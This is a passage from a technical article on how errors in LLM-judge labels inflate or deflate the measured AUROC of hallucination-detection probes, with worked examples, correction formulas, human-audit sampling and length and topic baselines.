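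However, the judge's errors shrink the gap between the probes by a factor of 1 − a − b. At a factor of 0.5, a true gap of 0.01 becomes 0.005. In the earlier DeLong example, that would raise the number of positives needed from about 385 to about 1,540 if the score differences varied as much as before. More judge labels are cheap, so this problem is easier to solve than most others that wrong labels cause.

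Recall at a fixed false-positive rate suffers more. If a cut-off catches a share R of hallucinated answers and flags a share F of supported ones, then the judge's labels give

judged recall = (1 − a)R + aF;

judged false-positive rate = (1 − b)F + bR.

The term bR can make the reported recall too low at strict cut-offs. At one cut-off, Probe A from the previous section catches 60% of hallucinated answers with no false alarms. If 2% of the judge's negatives are really hallucinated, that cut-off has a judged false-positive rate of 1.2%, and all of these apparent false positives are hallucinations that the judge missed. To bring the judged rate down to 1%, the evaluator would have to raise the cut-off and would report a recall of at most 50%, while the true recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 60.4%.

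To calculate the true AUROC from the judged one, an evaluator needs a and b. Menon and colleagues point out that the judge's labels alone do not determine these values. They can be estimated under extra assumptions about the data, but a sample of human labels is a more direct source. The evaluator can also use the human labels to check independence, which is not possible with judge labels alone.

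### When the probe predicts the judge's mistakes

Suppose a test set has 40 hallucinated answers and 60 supported answers, and half of each group are long. A probe that detects only length gives every long answer a score of 1 and every short answer a score of 0, so its scores carry no information about hallucination. Of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one hallucinated and one supported answer, 600 are in the right order, 600 are in the wrong order and 1,200 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the true AUROC is 0.50.

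Now suppose the judge flags all 40 hallucinated answers but also flags 20 of the long supported ones, perhaps because long answers contain more details that could be wrong. Its labels give 60 positives, of which 40 are long, and 40 negatives, of which 10 are long, so there are again 2,400 pairs. The probe ranks 40 × 30 = 1,200 of them correctly and ties on 40 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 1,000, so its judged AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or 0.71.

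The formula for independent errors would have given an AUROC of 0.50, because independent errors don't change the AUROC of a probe at chance. The formula fails here because the wrongly flagged answers are all long and the probe gives all of them its highest score. These are shared errors, meaning mistakes by the judge that the probe's score also predicts.

Two other probes on the same answers make the problem clearer. One scores every hallucinated answer 1 and every supported answer 0. The other reproduces the judge's labels, including the mistakes.

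| Probe | True AUROC | Judged AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises only length | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Separates hallucinated from supported perfectly | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Reproduces the judge's labels | 0.83 | 1.00 |

An evaluator with only the judge's labels would choose the imitator over the perfect probe. Those labels are no longer guaranteed to rank probes correctly, and the ceiling on the measured AUROC no longer applies.

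The probe's AUROC depends on which supported answers the judge wrongly flagged, and the judge's confusion matrix doesn't show this. In the length example, the judge has a sensitivity of 100%, a false-positive rate of 33% and a kappa of 0.62. If it had wrongly flagged ten long and ten short supported answers instead of 20 long ones, all three figures would be the same, but the length probe's AUROC would be 0.50. With human labels, an evaluator can take only the answers that people accepted and compute the AUROC of the probe's score for predicting the judge's flags. This AUROC is about 0.5 when the judge's errors are independent of the probe's score, and 0.88 in the length example.

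Dependent errors can also lower the AUROC. If the judge had flagged 20 short supported answers, the length probe would have scored 0.29. A real probe may agree with some of the judge's errors and disagree with others, so a judged AUROC can equal the true one even when many labels are wrong.

Length is a realistic example, since it caused most of the word-overlap errors in the audit by Janiak and colleagues. A judge model can share errors with a probe in less obvious ways. If the judge and the generator learned the same false date, the judge may accept it, and the generator's hidden states may show no sign of uncertainty. The judge and the probe may also both mistake an unusual but correct answer for a hallucination. In that case, the same answers are hard for both to classify, even though neither relies on a shortcut.

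Mathematical results for errors that depend on the answer are weaker than the formula above. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) bounds the distance between a scorer's true AUROC and the best achievable one:

true shortfall ≤ [q(1 − q) / (π(1 − π))] × [1 / (1 − 2ρ)] × judged shortfall,

where q is the share of answers labelled positive, π is the true prevalence and ρ is the highest chance that any answer has of getting a wrong label. If q and π are equal and ρ is 0.3, a probe within 0.02 of the best possible judged AUROC is within 0.05 of the best possible true AUROC. The bound requires ρ to be below one half. The length example breaks that condition, because the judge mislabels two thirds of the long supported answers.

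To use the bound, an evaluator would also need to know the best possible judged AUROC. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best possible AUROC from probabilistic labels, even distorted ones, but its model of the distortion does not cover arbitrary errors that depend on the answer. When the pattern of a judge's mistakes is unknown, human labels remain the practical option.

### Swapping the test labels

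*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of test labels can inflate a detector's score. The researchers tested the same detectors on TRIVIA+, a set of retrieval-augmented answers, first against human faithfulness labels and then against several sets of flawed labels. One flawed set came from a judge model, whose labels matched the human ones on 74.9% of answers. In another, the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random.

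The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because some of the detectors return only yes or no. The few-shot detector uses the judge's prompt with three examples added, and the optimised detector uses an automatically rewritten version of the few-shot prompt. SelfCheckGPT, run here with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compares an answer with other sampled answers. The last detector is a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on human labels. The final column, calculated from the published precision and recall, gives the share of answers on which the detector would agree with the judge if their mistakes were independent within each true class.

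| Detector | F1: human labels | F1: judge labels | F1: random flips | Agreement with judge | Agreement if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 | 93% | 63% |
| Optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 | 91% | 62% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 | 75% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 | 69% | 62% |

Randomly flipping about 15% of the labels lowered every detector's score. The judge's labels contained more errors, about 25%, yet every detector scored higher on them than on the human labels.

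The prompted detectors gained most, probably because they are nearly the same system as the judge. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt for the judge's labels and for a detector with no examples. That detector ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and matched the judge's 74.9% accuracy on human labels, but its score on the judge's labels is missing from the results. The judge's labels are therefore almost certainly that detector's own output. An F1 of 0.929 then mostly measures how often a model gives the same verdict after three examples are added to its prompt.

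The published figures also allow a rough conversion to AUROC. For the few-shot prompt, the AUROC on human labels was 0.764. With a at 0.40 and b at 0.12, independent errors would have reduced this to 0.63, and a perfect detector would have scored 0.74. But the prompt's F1 and accuracy on the judge's labels imply an AUROC of about 0.93.

For the other two detectors, F1 exaggerates the effect. The judge flagged about 47% of answers and people flagged about 35%, and F1 tends to rise when there are more positives. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model had higher F1 but slightly lower accuracy on the judge's labels than on the human labels. They still agreed with the judge more often than they would have if their errors were independent of the judge's. Part of that extra agreement may come from their cut-offs, which the researchers chose to maximise F1 on the test set.

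The random flips lowered accuracy about as much as the theory predicts. With 15% of labels flipped, an accuracy of 73.8% should fall to 0.85 × 73.8% + 0.15 × 26.2%, or 66.7%, and the few-shot prompt's measured accuracy was 65.6%.

Chen and colleagues also made flawed labels from disagreements between annotators, again changing 15% of the labels. Adopting the labels of dissenting annotators changed F1 by at most 0.014, while substituting individual dissenting votes at random lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06. The researchers suspect that people disagree about hard answers, where detectors err in both directions and the errors roughly cancel, while random flips also change the labels of easy answers that detectors get right. If so, a nearly unchanged score is not evidence that the labels are accurate.

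These detectors work from text instead of hidden states, so none of them is a probe. A probe on another model's hidden states has less in common with the judge than a second prompt to the judge model does. The jump from 0.692 to 0.929 is therefore a poor estimate of how much a probe would gain. The human labels also have errors. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and the researchers combined several votes per sentence to improve accuracy.

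### Wrong labels in the training set

Wrong test labels change only the measured AUROC, whereas wrong training labels make the probe itself worse, which would lower its AUROC even on correctly labeled test data.

Random errors in training do surprisingly little harm if there is enough data. If the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is hallucinated, then for an answer x

chance that the judge flags x = f + (s − f) × chance that x is hallucinated.

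With s = 0.80 and f = 0.04, an answer that is 90% likely to be hallucinated is 72% likely to be flagged, and one that is 10% likely to be hallucinated is 12% likely to be flagged. The order stays the same, so a probe that learns to predict the flags also learns the right ranking. However, its scores are no longer accurate probabilities of hallucination, and it needs more training examples.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HaluNet* with a small neural network that takes the generator's hidden states and token probabilities as input. They flipped a share of the training labels at random and measured the AUROC on SQuAD questions that Llama-3-8B answered without the source passage.

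| Training labels flipped | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.827 |
| 5% | 0.818 |
| 10% | 0.824 |
| 20% | 0.819 |
| 30% | 0.791 |

The first value comes from one run and the others are averages of three. In the paper's main results, the AUROC for the same setting without flips is 0.810, so flipping up to 20% of the labels changed the AUROC by no more than the difference between runs. The training set had about 130,000 answers from SQuAD, and a probe trained on a few thousand could be more sensitive to flipped labels.

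*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a noisy judge does not reduce performance, based on a detector that hardly uses labels. The detector measures how uncertain the model was at each token and compares the average and the maximum with a reference distribution built from answers that a judge accepted. When the researchers flipped some of the labels used to build that reference, the median AUROC over 80 pairings of model and dataset stayed at 0.653, even with half the labels flipped.

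But flipping half the labels at random destroys all the information in them. A version of the detector that builds its reference from all answers, without any labels, also scored 0.653. The result is therefore weak evidence about probes, which learn their weights from labels. The experiment also does not measure how the judge's errors affect the reported AUROC, because Villani and colleagues left the test labels, which also came from a judge, unchanged.

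Judges make systematic mistakes, which are harder to average out than random ones. In the length example, people would label 40% of both the long and the short answers as hallucinated, while the judge flags 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones. A probe trained on the judge's labels will learn to score long answers higher, and with a larger training set it will only learn that rule more precisely.

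In the one direct comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on different training labels and scored every version on human labels. F1 was 0.663 with human training labels, 0.643 with the judge's labels and 0.631 with 15% of labels flipped at random. They warn in their introduction that errors that depend on the answer are especially harmful, but they found no significant difference between the kinds of error. Training on the judge's labels lowered F1 by 0.02, while testing on them had inflated the best prompted detector's score by 0.24. A team that can get only a few human labels should therefore use them in the test set.

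### Testing a probe on the labels it learned to imitate

In a circular evaluation, the labeller that supplied the training labels also supplies the test labels. A probe that has learned the labeller's mistakes then scores higher by repeating them. Keeping the test questions out of training does not prevent this, because the labeller makes the same kinds of mistakes on new questions.

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) appear to have run an evaluation of this kind in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. LLaMA-2-7B answered about 15,500 SQuAD v2 questions from given passages, with 5,000 of the questions reserved for testing. An automatic pipeline gave every answer two labels. One came from a Mistral-7B judge that read the passage. The other came from comparing the answer with the reference answers, or from checking for a refusal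 when the passage held no answer. The researchers trained their probes on the judge's labels. They do not state outright which label they used for the final test, but the study has no human labels, so the test labels came from the automatic pipeline in either case.

The best probe, a transformer that reads all 32 layers, reached an AUROC of 0.858 on the test answers. The researchers conclude that hidden states alone are enough to detect hallucinations. If the judge supplied the test labels, the result shows only that hidden states predict Mistral-7B's labels. In that case, how close the probe comes to detecting hallucinations depends on how often Mistral-7B labeled answers correctly, which nobody checked.

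Two other results in the paper suggest caution. Similarity between the answer and the reference answers had an AUROC of only 0.41 to 0.42. Reversing the score would raise that to at most 0.59, which is still low for a comparison with the correct answer. Questions without a reference answer may explain part of the low AUROC, but inaccurate labels could too. Salehmohamed and colleagues also found that hidden states varied more on answers where the two automatic labels disagreed. If both labels are meant to measure the same thing, at least one is wrong on each of those answers, so hidden states may contain information about where the labels go wrong. If they do, a probe can learn the judge's mistakes.

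This problem could have been worse in HaluNet, because the generator judged its own answers and the detector used the generator's hidden states as input. Tong and colleagues had the model judge each answer three times and took the majority verdict. This removes errors that vary by chance, but not errors the model repeats because it learned something false. The judge was also given the reference answer, and the passage if there was one, which should have prevented many of these repeated errors.

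The researchers also evaluated the detector against human labels instead of the judge's. Three annotators labelled 300 answers, chosen so that the judge had flagged half of them, and the researchers dropped 16 that were ambiguous. On the remaining 284, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.835 for logistic regression on the same features and 0.785 for the best sampling method. A detector trained entirely on a model's verdicts about its own answers can therefore rank answers well by human standards.

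The judge agreed with people on 94% of those answers, with a kappa of 0.88, although dropping the ambiguous answers probably removed some of the judge's errors. If the remaining errors were independent of the detector's score, the detector's AUROC against the judge's labels on the same answers would be about 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.374, or 0.83. A clearly higher value would be evidence that the judge and the detector share errors. Tong and colleagues already have both sets of labels and all the scores, so they could compute this AUROC without labelling more answers.

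## Correcting the AUROC with a small human-labelled sample

A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate how far the AUROC computed from the judge's labels is from the AUROC computed from human labels. The evaluator can also use them to check whether the judge's errors are independent of the probe's scores, and therefore whether the formula for independent errors applies.

Suppose a judge flags 600 of 2,000 answers as hallucinated and clears the other 1,400, and a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 against the judge's labels. Annotators label 150 random flagged answers and 150 random cleared ones. They find hallucinations in 120 of the flagged answers and 15 of the cleared ones.

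### From the sample to the whole test set

Each labelled flagged answer represents 600 / 150 = 4 answers in the test set, and each labelled cleared answer represents 1,400 / 150 = 9.33. Multiplying the counts by these weights gives an estimate for all 2,000 answers.

| | Hallucinated | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Cleared by the judge | 140 | 1,260 | 1,400 |
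| Total | 620 | 1,380 | 2,000 |

The estimated prevalence is 620 / 2,000, or 31%. The judge's sensitivity is 480 / 620, or 0.77, and its specificity (the share of supported answers it labels as supported) is 1,260 / 1,380, or 0.91. With only 300 labels, the 95% intervals are about 27% to 35% for prevalence, 0.68 to 0.85 for sensitivity and 0.88 to 0.94 for specificity.

Without the weights, sensitivity would be 120 / 135, or 0.89, and specificity 135 / 165, or 0.82. Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. Patients who test positive are more likely to get a biopsy, so missed cases are under-represented among patients whose diagnosis is known. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes its use in breast cancer diagnosis. The researcher takes the share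 of diseased patients among verified positives, applies it to the unverified positives, and does the same for the negatives. The table above shows the same calculation.

The correction assumes that illness does not affect which patients are verified, among those with the same test result and recorded characteristics. Doctors can break this assumption by ordering biopsies for patients who look unwell. An evaluator can satisfy it by sampling at random from the answers with each judge verdict, but only if every sampled answer gets a human label, including the ambiguous ones.

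The estimates depend heavily on how many hallucinations the annotators find among the few that the judge cleared. If they had found 10 instead of 15, the sensitivity would be 0.84, and if they had found 20, it would be 0.72. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) simulated a screening study and varied the number of missed cases among verified patients from 0 to 4. The corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. An evaluator who finds only two or three missed hallucinations should label more cleared answers before correcting the AUROC.

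### Inverting the independent-error formula

In the example, the share of wrong flags, a, is 30 / 150 = 0.20, and the share of wrongly cleared answers, b, is 15 / 150 = 0.10. Solving the formula for the true AUROC gives

true AUROC = 0.5 + (judged AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − a − b) = 0.5 + 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.93.

The correction is large and is justified only if the errors are independent. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) applied a similar correction to a classifier of nuclear particles and found that the classifier was much more accurate than it had appeared on the contaminated test data. Independence is easier to defend for contaminated measurements than for a judge that reads the same answers as the probe.

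Dividing by 0.70 also enlarges the sampling error. The judged AUROC has a standard error of about 0.012 on 2,000 answers. The corrected AUROC has a standard error of about 0.030, including the uncertainty in a and b, so its interval is 0.87 to 0.99. With a worse judge, the formula can return a value above 1, which means the judged AUROC is above the ceiling for independent errors.

### Weighting the human-labelled pairs

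The evaluator can avoid the independence assumption by computing the AUROC from the human labels. The calculation compares each hallucinated answer i in the audit sample with each supported answer j:

human AUROC = Σ wᵢ wⱼ cᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢ wⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if the hallucinated answer scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ and wⱼ are 4 for flagged answers and 9.33 for cleared ones. The table shows the calculation with made-up results for the share of pairs in the right order.

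| Hallucinated answer | Supported answer | Labelled pairs | Weight per pair | Total weight | In the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | flagged | 120 × 30 = 3,600 | 16 | 57,600 | 66% |
| flagged | cleared | 120 × 135 = 16,200 | 37.3 | 604,800 | 83% |
| cleared | flagged | 15 × 30 = 450 | 37.3 | 16,800 | 38% |
| cleared | cleared | 15 × 135 = 2,025 | 87.1 | 176,400 | 60% |

The weights add up to 620 × 1,380 = 855,600, the estimated number of pairs in the whole test set. Pairs in the right order have a total weight of about 652,000, so the human AUROC is 0.76. Without weights it would be 0.77. The difference is small here, but it grows when the probe ranks the missed hallucinations much worse than the caught ones.

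With 135 hallucinated and 165 supported answers, an unweighted AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.028. Unequal weights reduce the effective number of answers, which is roughly

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

This gives 119 hallucinated answers and 156 supported ones, so the standard error rises to about 0.030 and the 95% interval is 0.70 to 0.82. A bootstrap that draws 150 flagged and 150 cleared answers each time gives a more direct estimate.

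Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, study this kind of estimate for any statistic computed from pairs or larger groups, including the AUROC. They warn that multiplying two weights can greatly inflate the variance, and found that dividing by the total weight of the labelled pairs, as above, can reduce it considerably. They also choose which answers to label, favouring those where the expected gap between the human and predicted labels would change the statistic most. They mix in 30% uniform sampling because some answers would otherwise have a very small chance of selection and, if selected, an enormous weight.

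The weighted human AUROC of 0.76 is 0.17 below the 0.93 from the inverted formula. If the two estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.042, making the gap about four standard errors. Because the estimates share human labels, the evaluator should compute both on each bootstrap draw and check the interval for the difference. Even so, a gap this large would be very unlikely to come from sampling alone. The judge and the probe must share errors, so the evaluator has to discard the 0.93.

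If the human AUROC is 0.76, independent errors would have lowered the judged AUROC to 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.26, or 0.68. It was 0.80, so the shared errors raised it by about 0.12. The audit shows that the formula overcorrects, but it does not establish that the judged AUROC is too high, because the human interval of 0.70 to 0.82 includes 0.80.

The inverted formula is a poor choice here even if the errors are independent. If the human AUROC were 0.93, the weighted estimate would have a standard error of about 0.02, smaller than the formula's 0.03. The formula is mainly useful for interpreting published results that include the judge's confusion matrix but not the probe's scores on the audited answers.

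### Combining human and judge labels

The weighted human AUROC ignores the 1,700 answers that only the judge labelled. To use them, the evaluator also computes the judged AUROC on the 300 audited answers and adds the difference between human and judge to the judged AUROC on the full set:

combined AUROC = judged AUROC on all answers + (human AUROC on the audit sample − judged AUROC on the audit sample).

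If the judged AUROC on the audit sample is 0.79, the combined AUROC is 0.80 + (0.76 − 0.79), or 0.77. The judged AUROC on the sample needs no weights, because the weights are equal among flagged answers and equal among cleared answers.

This approach, called prediction-powered inference, does not require independent errors. Since the audited answers are a random sample within each verdict, the judged AUROC on the sample should match the judged AUROC on all answers, apart from sampling error. However bad the judge is, the two judged AUROCs therefore cancel on average and leave the human AUROC.

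A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, point out that the original method can give wider intervals than human labels alone when the predictions are inaccurate. They multiply the correction by a number λ, which here gives

combined AUROC = human AUROC on the sample + λ × (judged AUROC on all answers − judged AUROC on the sample).

At λ = 1 this is the same as the previous formula, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extended the method to the AUROC and proved that, in large samples, the estimate with the best λ never has a higher variance than the estimate from the human labels alone.

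The gain depends on a correlation, ρ. Every answer pulls the AUROC up or down according to how it ranks against the other class. ρ measures how closely an answer's pull on the human AUROC matches its pull on the judged one. If the judge clears a hallucinated answer with a high probe score, the answer raises the human AUROC and lowers the judged one, which reduces ρ. For a simple random audit, the formula by Zou and colleagues becomes

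variance with the best λ = variance with human labels alone × (1 − uρ²),

where u is the share of answers without human labels, here 0.85. The table starts from a standard error of 0.030 with human labels alone, and assumes that the answers' pulls on the two AUROCs vary equally.

| ρ | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.7 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
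| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 0.3 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

If the correlation ρ is below 0.5, leaving λ at 1 makes the interval wider. In the worked example, ρ is only about 0.5 if the probe's scores follow normal distributions that reproduce the pair table. The best λ would then lower the standard error from 0.030 to about 0.027, as much as adding about 80 human labels would. The interval would be roughly 0.72 to 0.82.

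Labelling more answers with the judge reduces the standard error only up to a point. Even with millions of judge labels, u cannot exceed 1, so at a correlation of 0.5 the standard error cannot fall below 0.026. A better judge would reduce it much further.

Published gains are similar. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding judgments by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about as much as 18 more annotations would have. The method was also used in a production system to identify the best of three variants from 100 human labels, and a live test with users confirmed the ranking.

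### Reusing the judge's error rates on another generator

A team that has audited its judge on one generator may want to skip the audit for the next. Suppose the same judge flags 20% of a new generator's answers. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease prevalence for an imperfect test, gives

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.20 + 0.913 − 1) / (0.774 + 0.913 − 1) = 16%.

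At this lower prevalence, a rises to 0.36 and b falls to 0.05, even if the judge's error rates have not changed. The factor in the independent-error formula is therefore 0.59 instead of 0.70. If the judge flagged fewer than 8.7% of the new answers, the estimated prevalence would be negative, a sign that the judge's false-positive rate has changed or that the audit measured it inaccurately.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends this estimator for judge-based accuracy scores. It shows that the estimator stays valid when the proportion of correct answers differs between the audited sample and the test set, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation, because the audited answers don't represent the test set. But *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge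 Evaluation* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance when the audit is a random sample of the test set.

Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a judge's error rates can differ between generators. He had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark, and computed Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the worked example, J is 0.69.

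| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimator divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. In one comparison of two models, using the same error rates for both gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Fiedler studied accuracy, but the independent-error formula for AUROC also relies on the judge's error rates and has the same weakness. A new generator therefore needs its own audit. Even if the judge's error rates stay the same, its mistakes may be related to the probe's scores differently on the new generator.

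### How many labels it takes to tell 0.80 from 0.85

The 300 labels in the example are too few to reliably distinguish an AUROC of 0.85 from one of 0.80. They give a standard error of about 0.028 at an AUROC of 0.80, so a probe with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have less than an even chance of scoring significantly above 0.80. The next table shows how many answers people would need to label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. It assumes the same prevalence and judge error rates, with half the labels on flagged answers. For two probes tested on the same answers, the correlation describes how closely their AUROCs vary together across samples.

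| Comparison | Answers to label |
|---|---|
| One probe against a fixed target of 0.80 | about 670 |
| Two probes on the same answers, correlation 0.8 | about 270 |
| Two probes on the same answers, correlation 0.5 | about 650 |
| Two probes on separate sets of answers | about 1,290 per probe |

Testing both probes on the same answers saves the most labels when the probes are similar, such as two linear probes on neighbouring layers. With two annotators per answer, 670 answers need 1,340 human verdicts, plus any tie-breaking. Adding the judge's labels with the best λ and a correlation ρ of 0.5 would reduce the 670 answers needed to about 550. Detecting an AUROC gap of 0.01 would take about 25 times as many labels as detecting a gap of 0.05, which is more than most teams can collect.

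### What to report

To correct an AUROC, a reader needs the number of examples with each combination of judge and human label, because the agreement rate alone doesn't show which kind of error the judge made. Kogilathota and colleagues had three experts label 200 examples, and their GPT-4 judge matched the consensus on 97% of them. In one application domain, the judge labelled about 7% of answers as hallucinated, and a probe had an AUROC of 0.797. If the 3% error rate applied there, the independent-error formula would correct the AUROC to 0.81 if every error was a missed hallucination, and to an impossible 1.02 if every error was a false flag. The four counts would show which correction is closer.

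Fujikawa and Sato publish the counts and state that their AUROCs measure agreement with automatic labels. An evaluator who has human labels for the probe's own test answers can also publish a human AUROC. A full report for the worked example would contain the following.

| Item | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Judged AUROC, all answers | 0.80 (0.78 to 0.82) |
| Human AUROC, weighted | 0.76 (0.70 to 0.82) |
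| Combined AUROC, with λ | 0.77 (0.72 to 0.82), λ = 0.6 |
| Human labels on flagged answers | 120 hallucinated, 30 supported |
| Human labels on cleared answers | 15 hallucinated, 135 supported |
| Sampling | 150 of 600 flagged and 150 of 1,400 cleared, drawn at random |
| Human labelling | Written criterion, rule for refusals, agreement between annotators |
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, evidence supplied, date of the run |

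Publishing a file with each answer's probe score, judge verdict, human label and weight takes little extra work, and other researchers could use it to recompute every figure or test a new probe against the same human labels.

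## Ruling out length, wording and other shortcuts

Even with correct labels, a probe can reach a high AUROC without detecting hallucination. The hallucinated answers in a test set may be longer than the others, cover harder topics, come from a different dataset, or share the phrasing of whoever wrote the errors. Hidden states contain information about all of these, and training fits the probe to whatever predicts the labels. An evaluator can find out how much a shortcut could contribute by scoring the same answers using only that shortcut.

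### Answer length

The simplest baseline scores each answer by its number of words. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers about financial filings, with each pair sharing a question and a source. Hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Three quarters of the hallucinated answers had at least 55 words, well above the median for faithful answers. Checking for digits was nearly useless by comparison, with an AUROC of 0.52, because 71.1% of hallucinated answers and 66.9% of faithful ones contained a number.

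HaluEval, a public benchmark whose hallucinated answers ChatGPT wrote on request, has an even larger gap in length. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), its hallucinated answers to questions average 66 characters, and its correct answers average 14. About 90% of the correct answers but only 5% of the hallucinated ones have fewer than 25 characters. A rule that flags every answer with 25 or more characters as hallucinated would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.95 − 0.10) / 2, or about 0.93.

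Length also matters when models write their own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers the judge labeled wrong were longer and varied more in length, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. The link between length and error is partly real, since an answer with more claims has more chances to include a false one. But length can be measured without a probe, and a probe that mostly measures length will flag long correct answers and miss short false ones.

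Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether their probes relied on length by sorting the answers by length, dividing them into ten equal groups, and counting only pairs in which both answers belonged to the same group. A probe that detects only length should fall to an AUROC of about 0.5, because the two answers in each pair are about equally long. Length alone scored 0.664 on the whole test set, but their best probe fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when compared within groups, so length accounts for little of its ranking.

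Length could have a larger effect within one task. It had an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering, but 0.515 on summaries and 0.482 on text written from structured data. The researchers report the decile test only for all three tasks together, and running it on each task would be more informative. The evaluator should also compute the AUROC of length within each decile, since the longest tenth can still cover a wide range of lengths.

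### Labels that also depend on length

Length can also cause shared errors if the labels and the detector are both biased against long answers. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty measures on four datasets and four models, with seven ways of labelling the answers. One common measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.005 for fifty, so long answers look uncertain. ROUGE-L, one of the labelling methods, also marks long answers wrong, so the measure scores higher when it makes the same mistakes.

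Counting tokens or characters was competitive with the other measures when the labels came from word overlap or text embeddings, but came last when they came from judge models. The relative performance of probes also changed a great deal with the labelling method. Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models because they agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. They also warn that using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector could inflate the AUROC again.

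Length bias can also lower a measure's score. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), the perplexity and average token entropy of Llama 3.1 8B tended to fall as its outputs got longer. Labels that penalise long answers would make these measures look worse than they are.

Length came last under judge labels but did well in *The Illusion of Progress*. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different models, datasets and prompts, and a baseline can come last with an AUROC well above 0.5. A length baseline from another test set is therefore a poor substitute for one computed on the probe's own test set.

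### Topic and dataset of origin

If a model answers history questions more accurately than chemistry questions, a probe can predict its errors by detecting the subject. A classifier given only the question serves as a control. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used several such controls, including one given only the question's category. The researchers had chosen three categories that differed in difficulty, and the model's accuracy on them was 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%.

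The hidden-state probe beat the best of these baselines by 2.4 points at predicting whether an answer was correct, but was 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Scores varied by 3 to 6 points between cross-validation folds, so neither difference is good evidence that one method is better. Nearly everything the probe detected about correctness was also available from the question. The probe was clearly better at distinguishing refusals from invented answers, beating a text classifier by 7.4 points.

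The within-question AUROC described earlier shows whether a probe does more than recognise hard questions.

Pooling answers from several datasets can inflate the AUROC, just as pooling answers from several generators can, because a probe can recognise each dataset by its formatting. To check for this, the evaluator can score every answer with its dataset's hallucination rate and compute the AUROC of those scores, then compute the probe's AUROC within each dataset. The best probe by Rathmayr and colleagues had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, but its average across the three tasks was 0.859, a larger drop than in the length test.

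### Planted errors and text-only classifiers

Benchmark builders often ask a model to write the wrong answers, and patterns in the model's writing can reveal which answers are wrong. To measure this effect, an evaluator can train a text-only classifier on the same answers as the probe. The classifier is usually logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count each word in an answer and give less weight to words that occur in many answers. If the labels concern faithfulness, the classifier should be given the answer without the source passages. It then can't check whether the passages support the answer, so any AUROC above 0.5 must come from something else.

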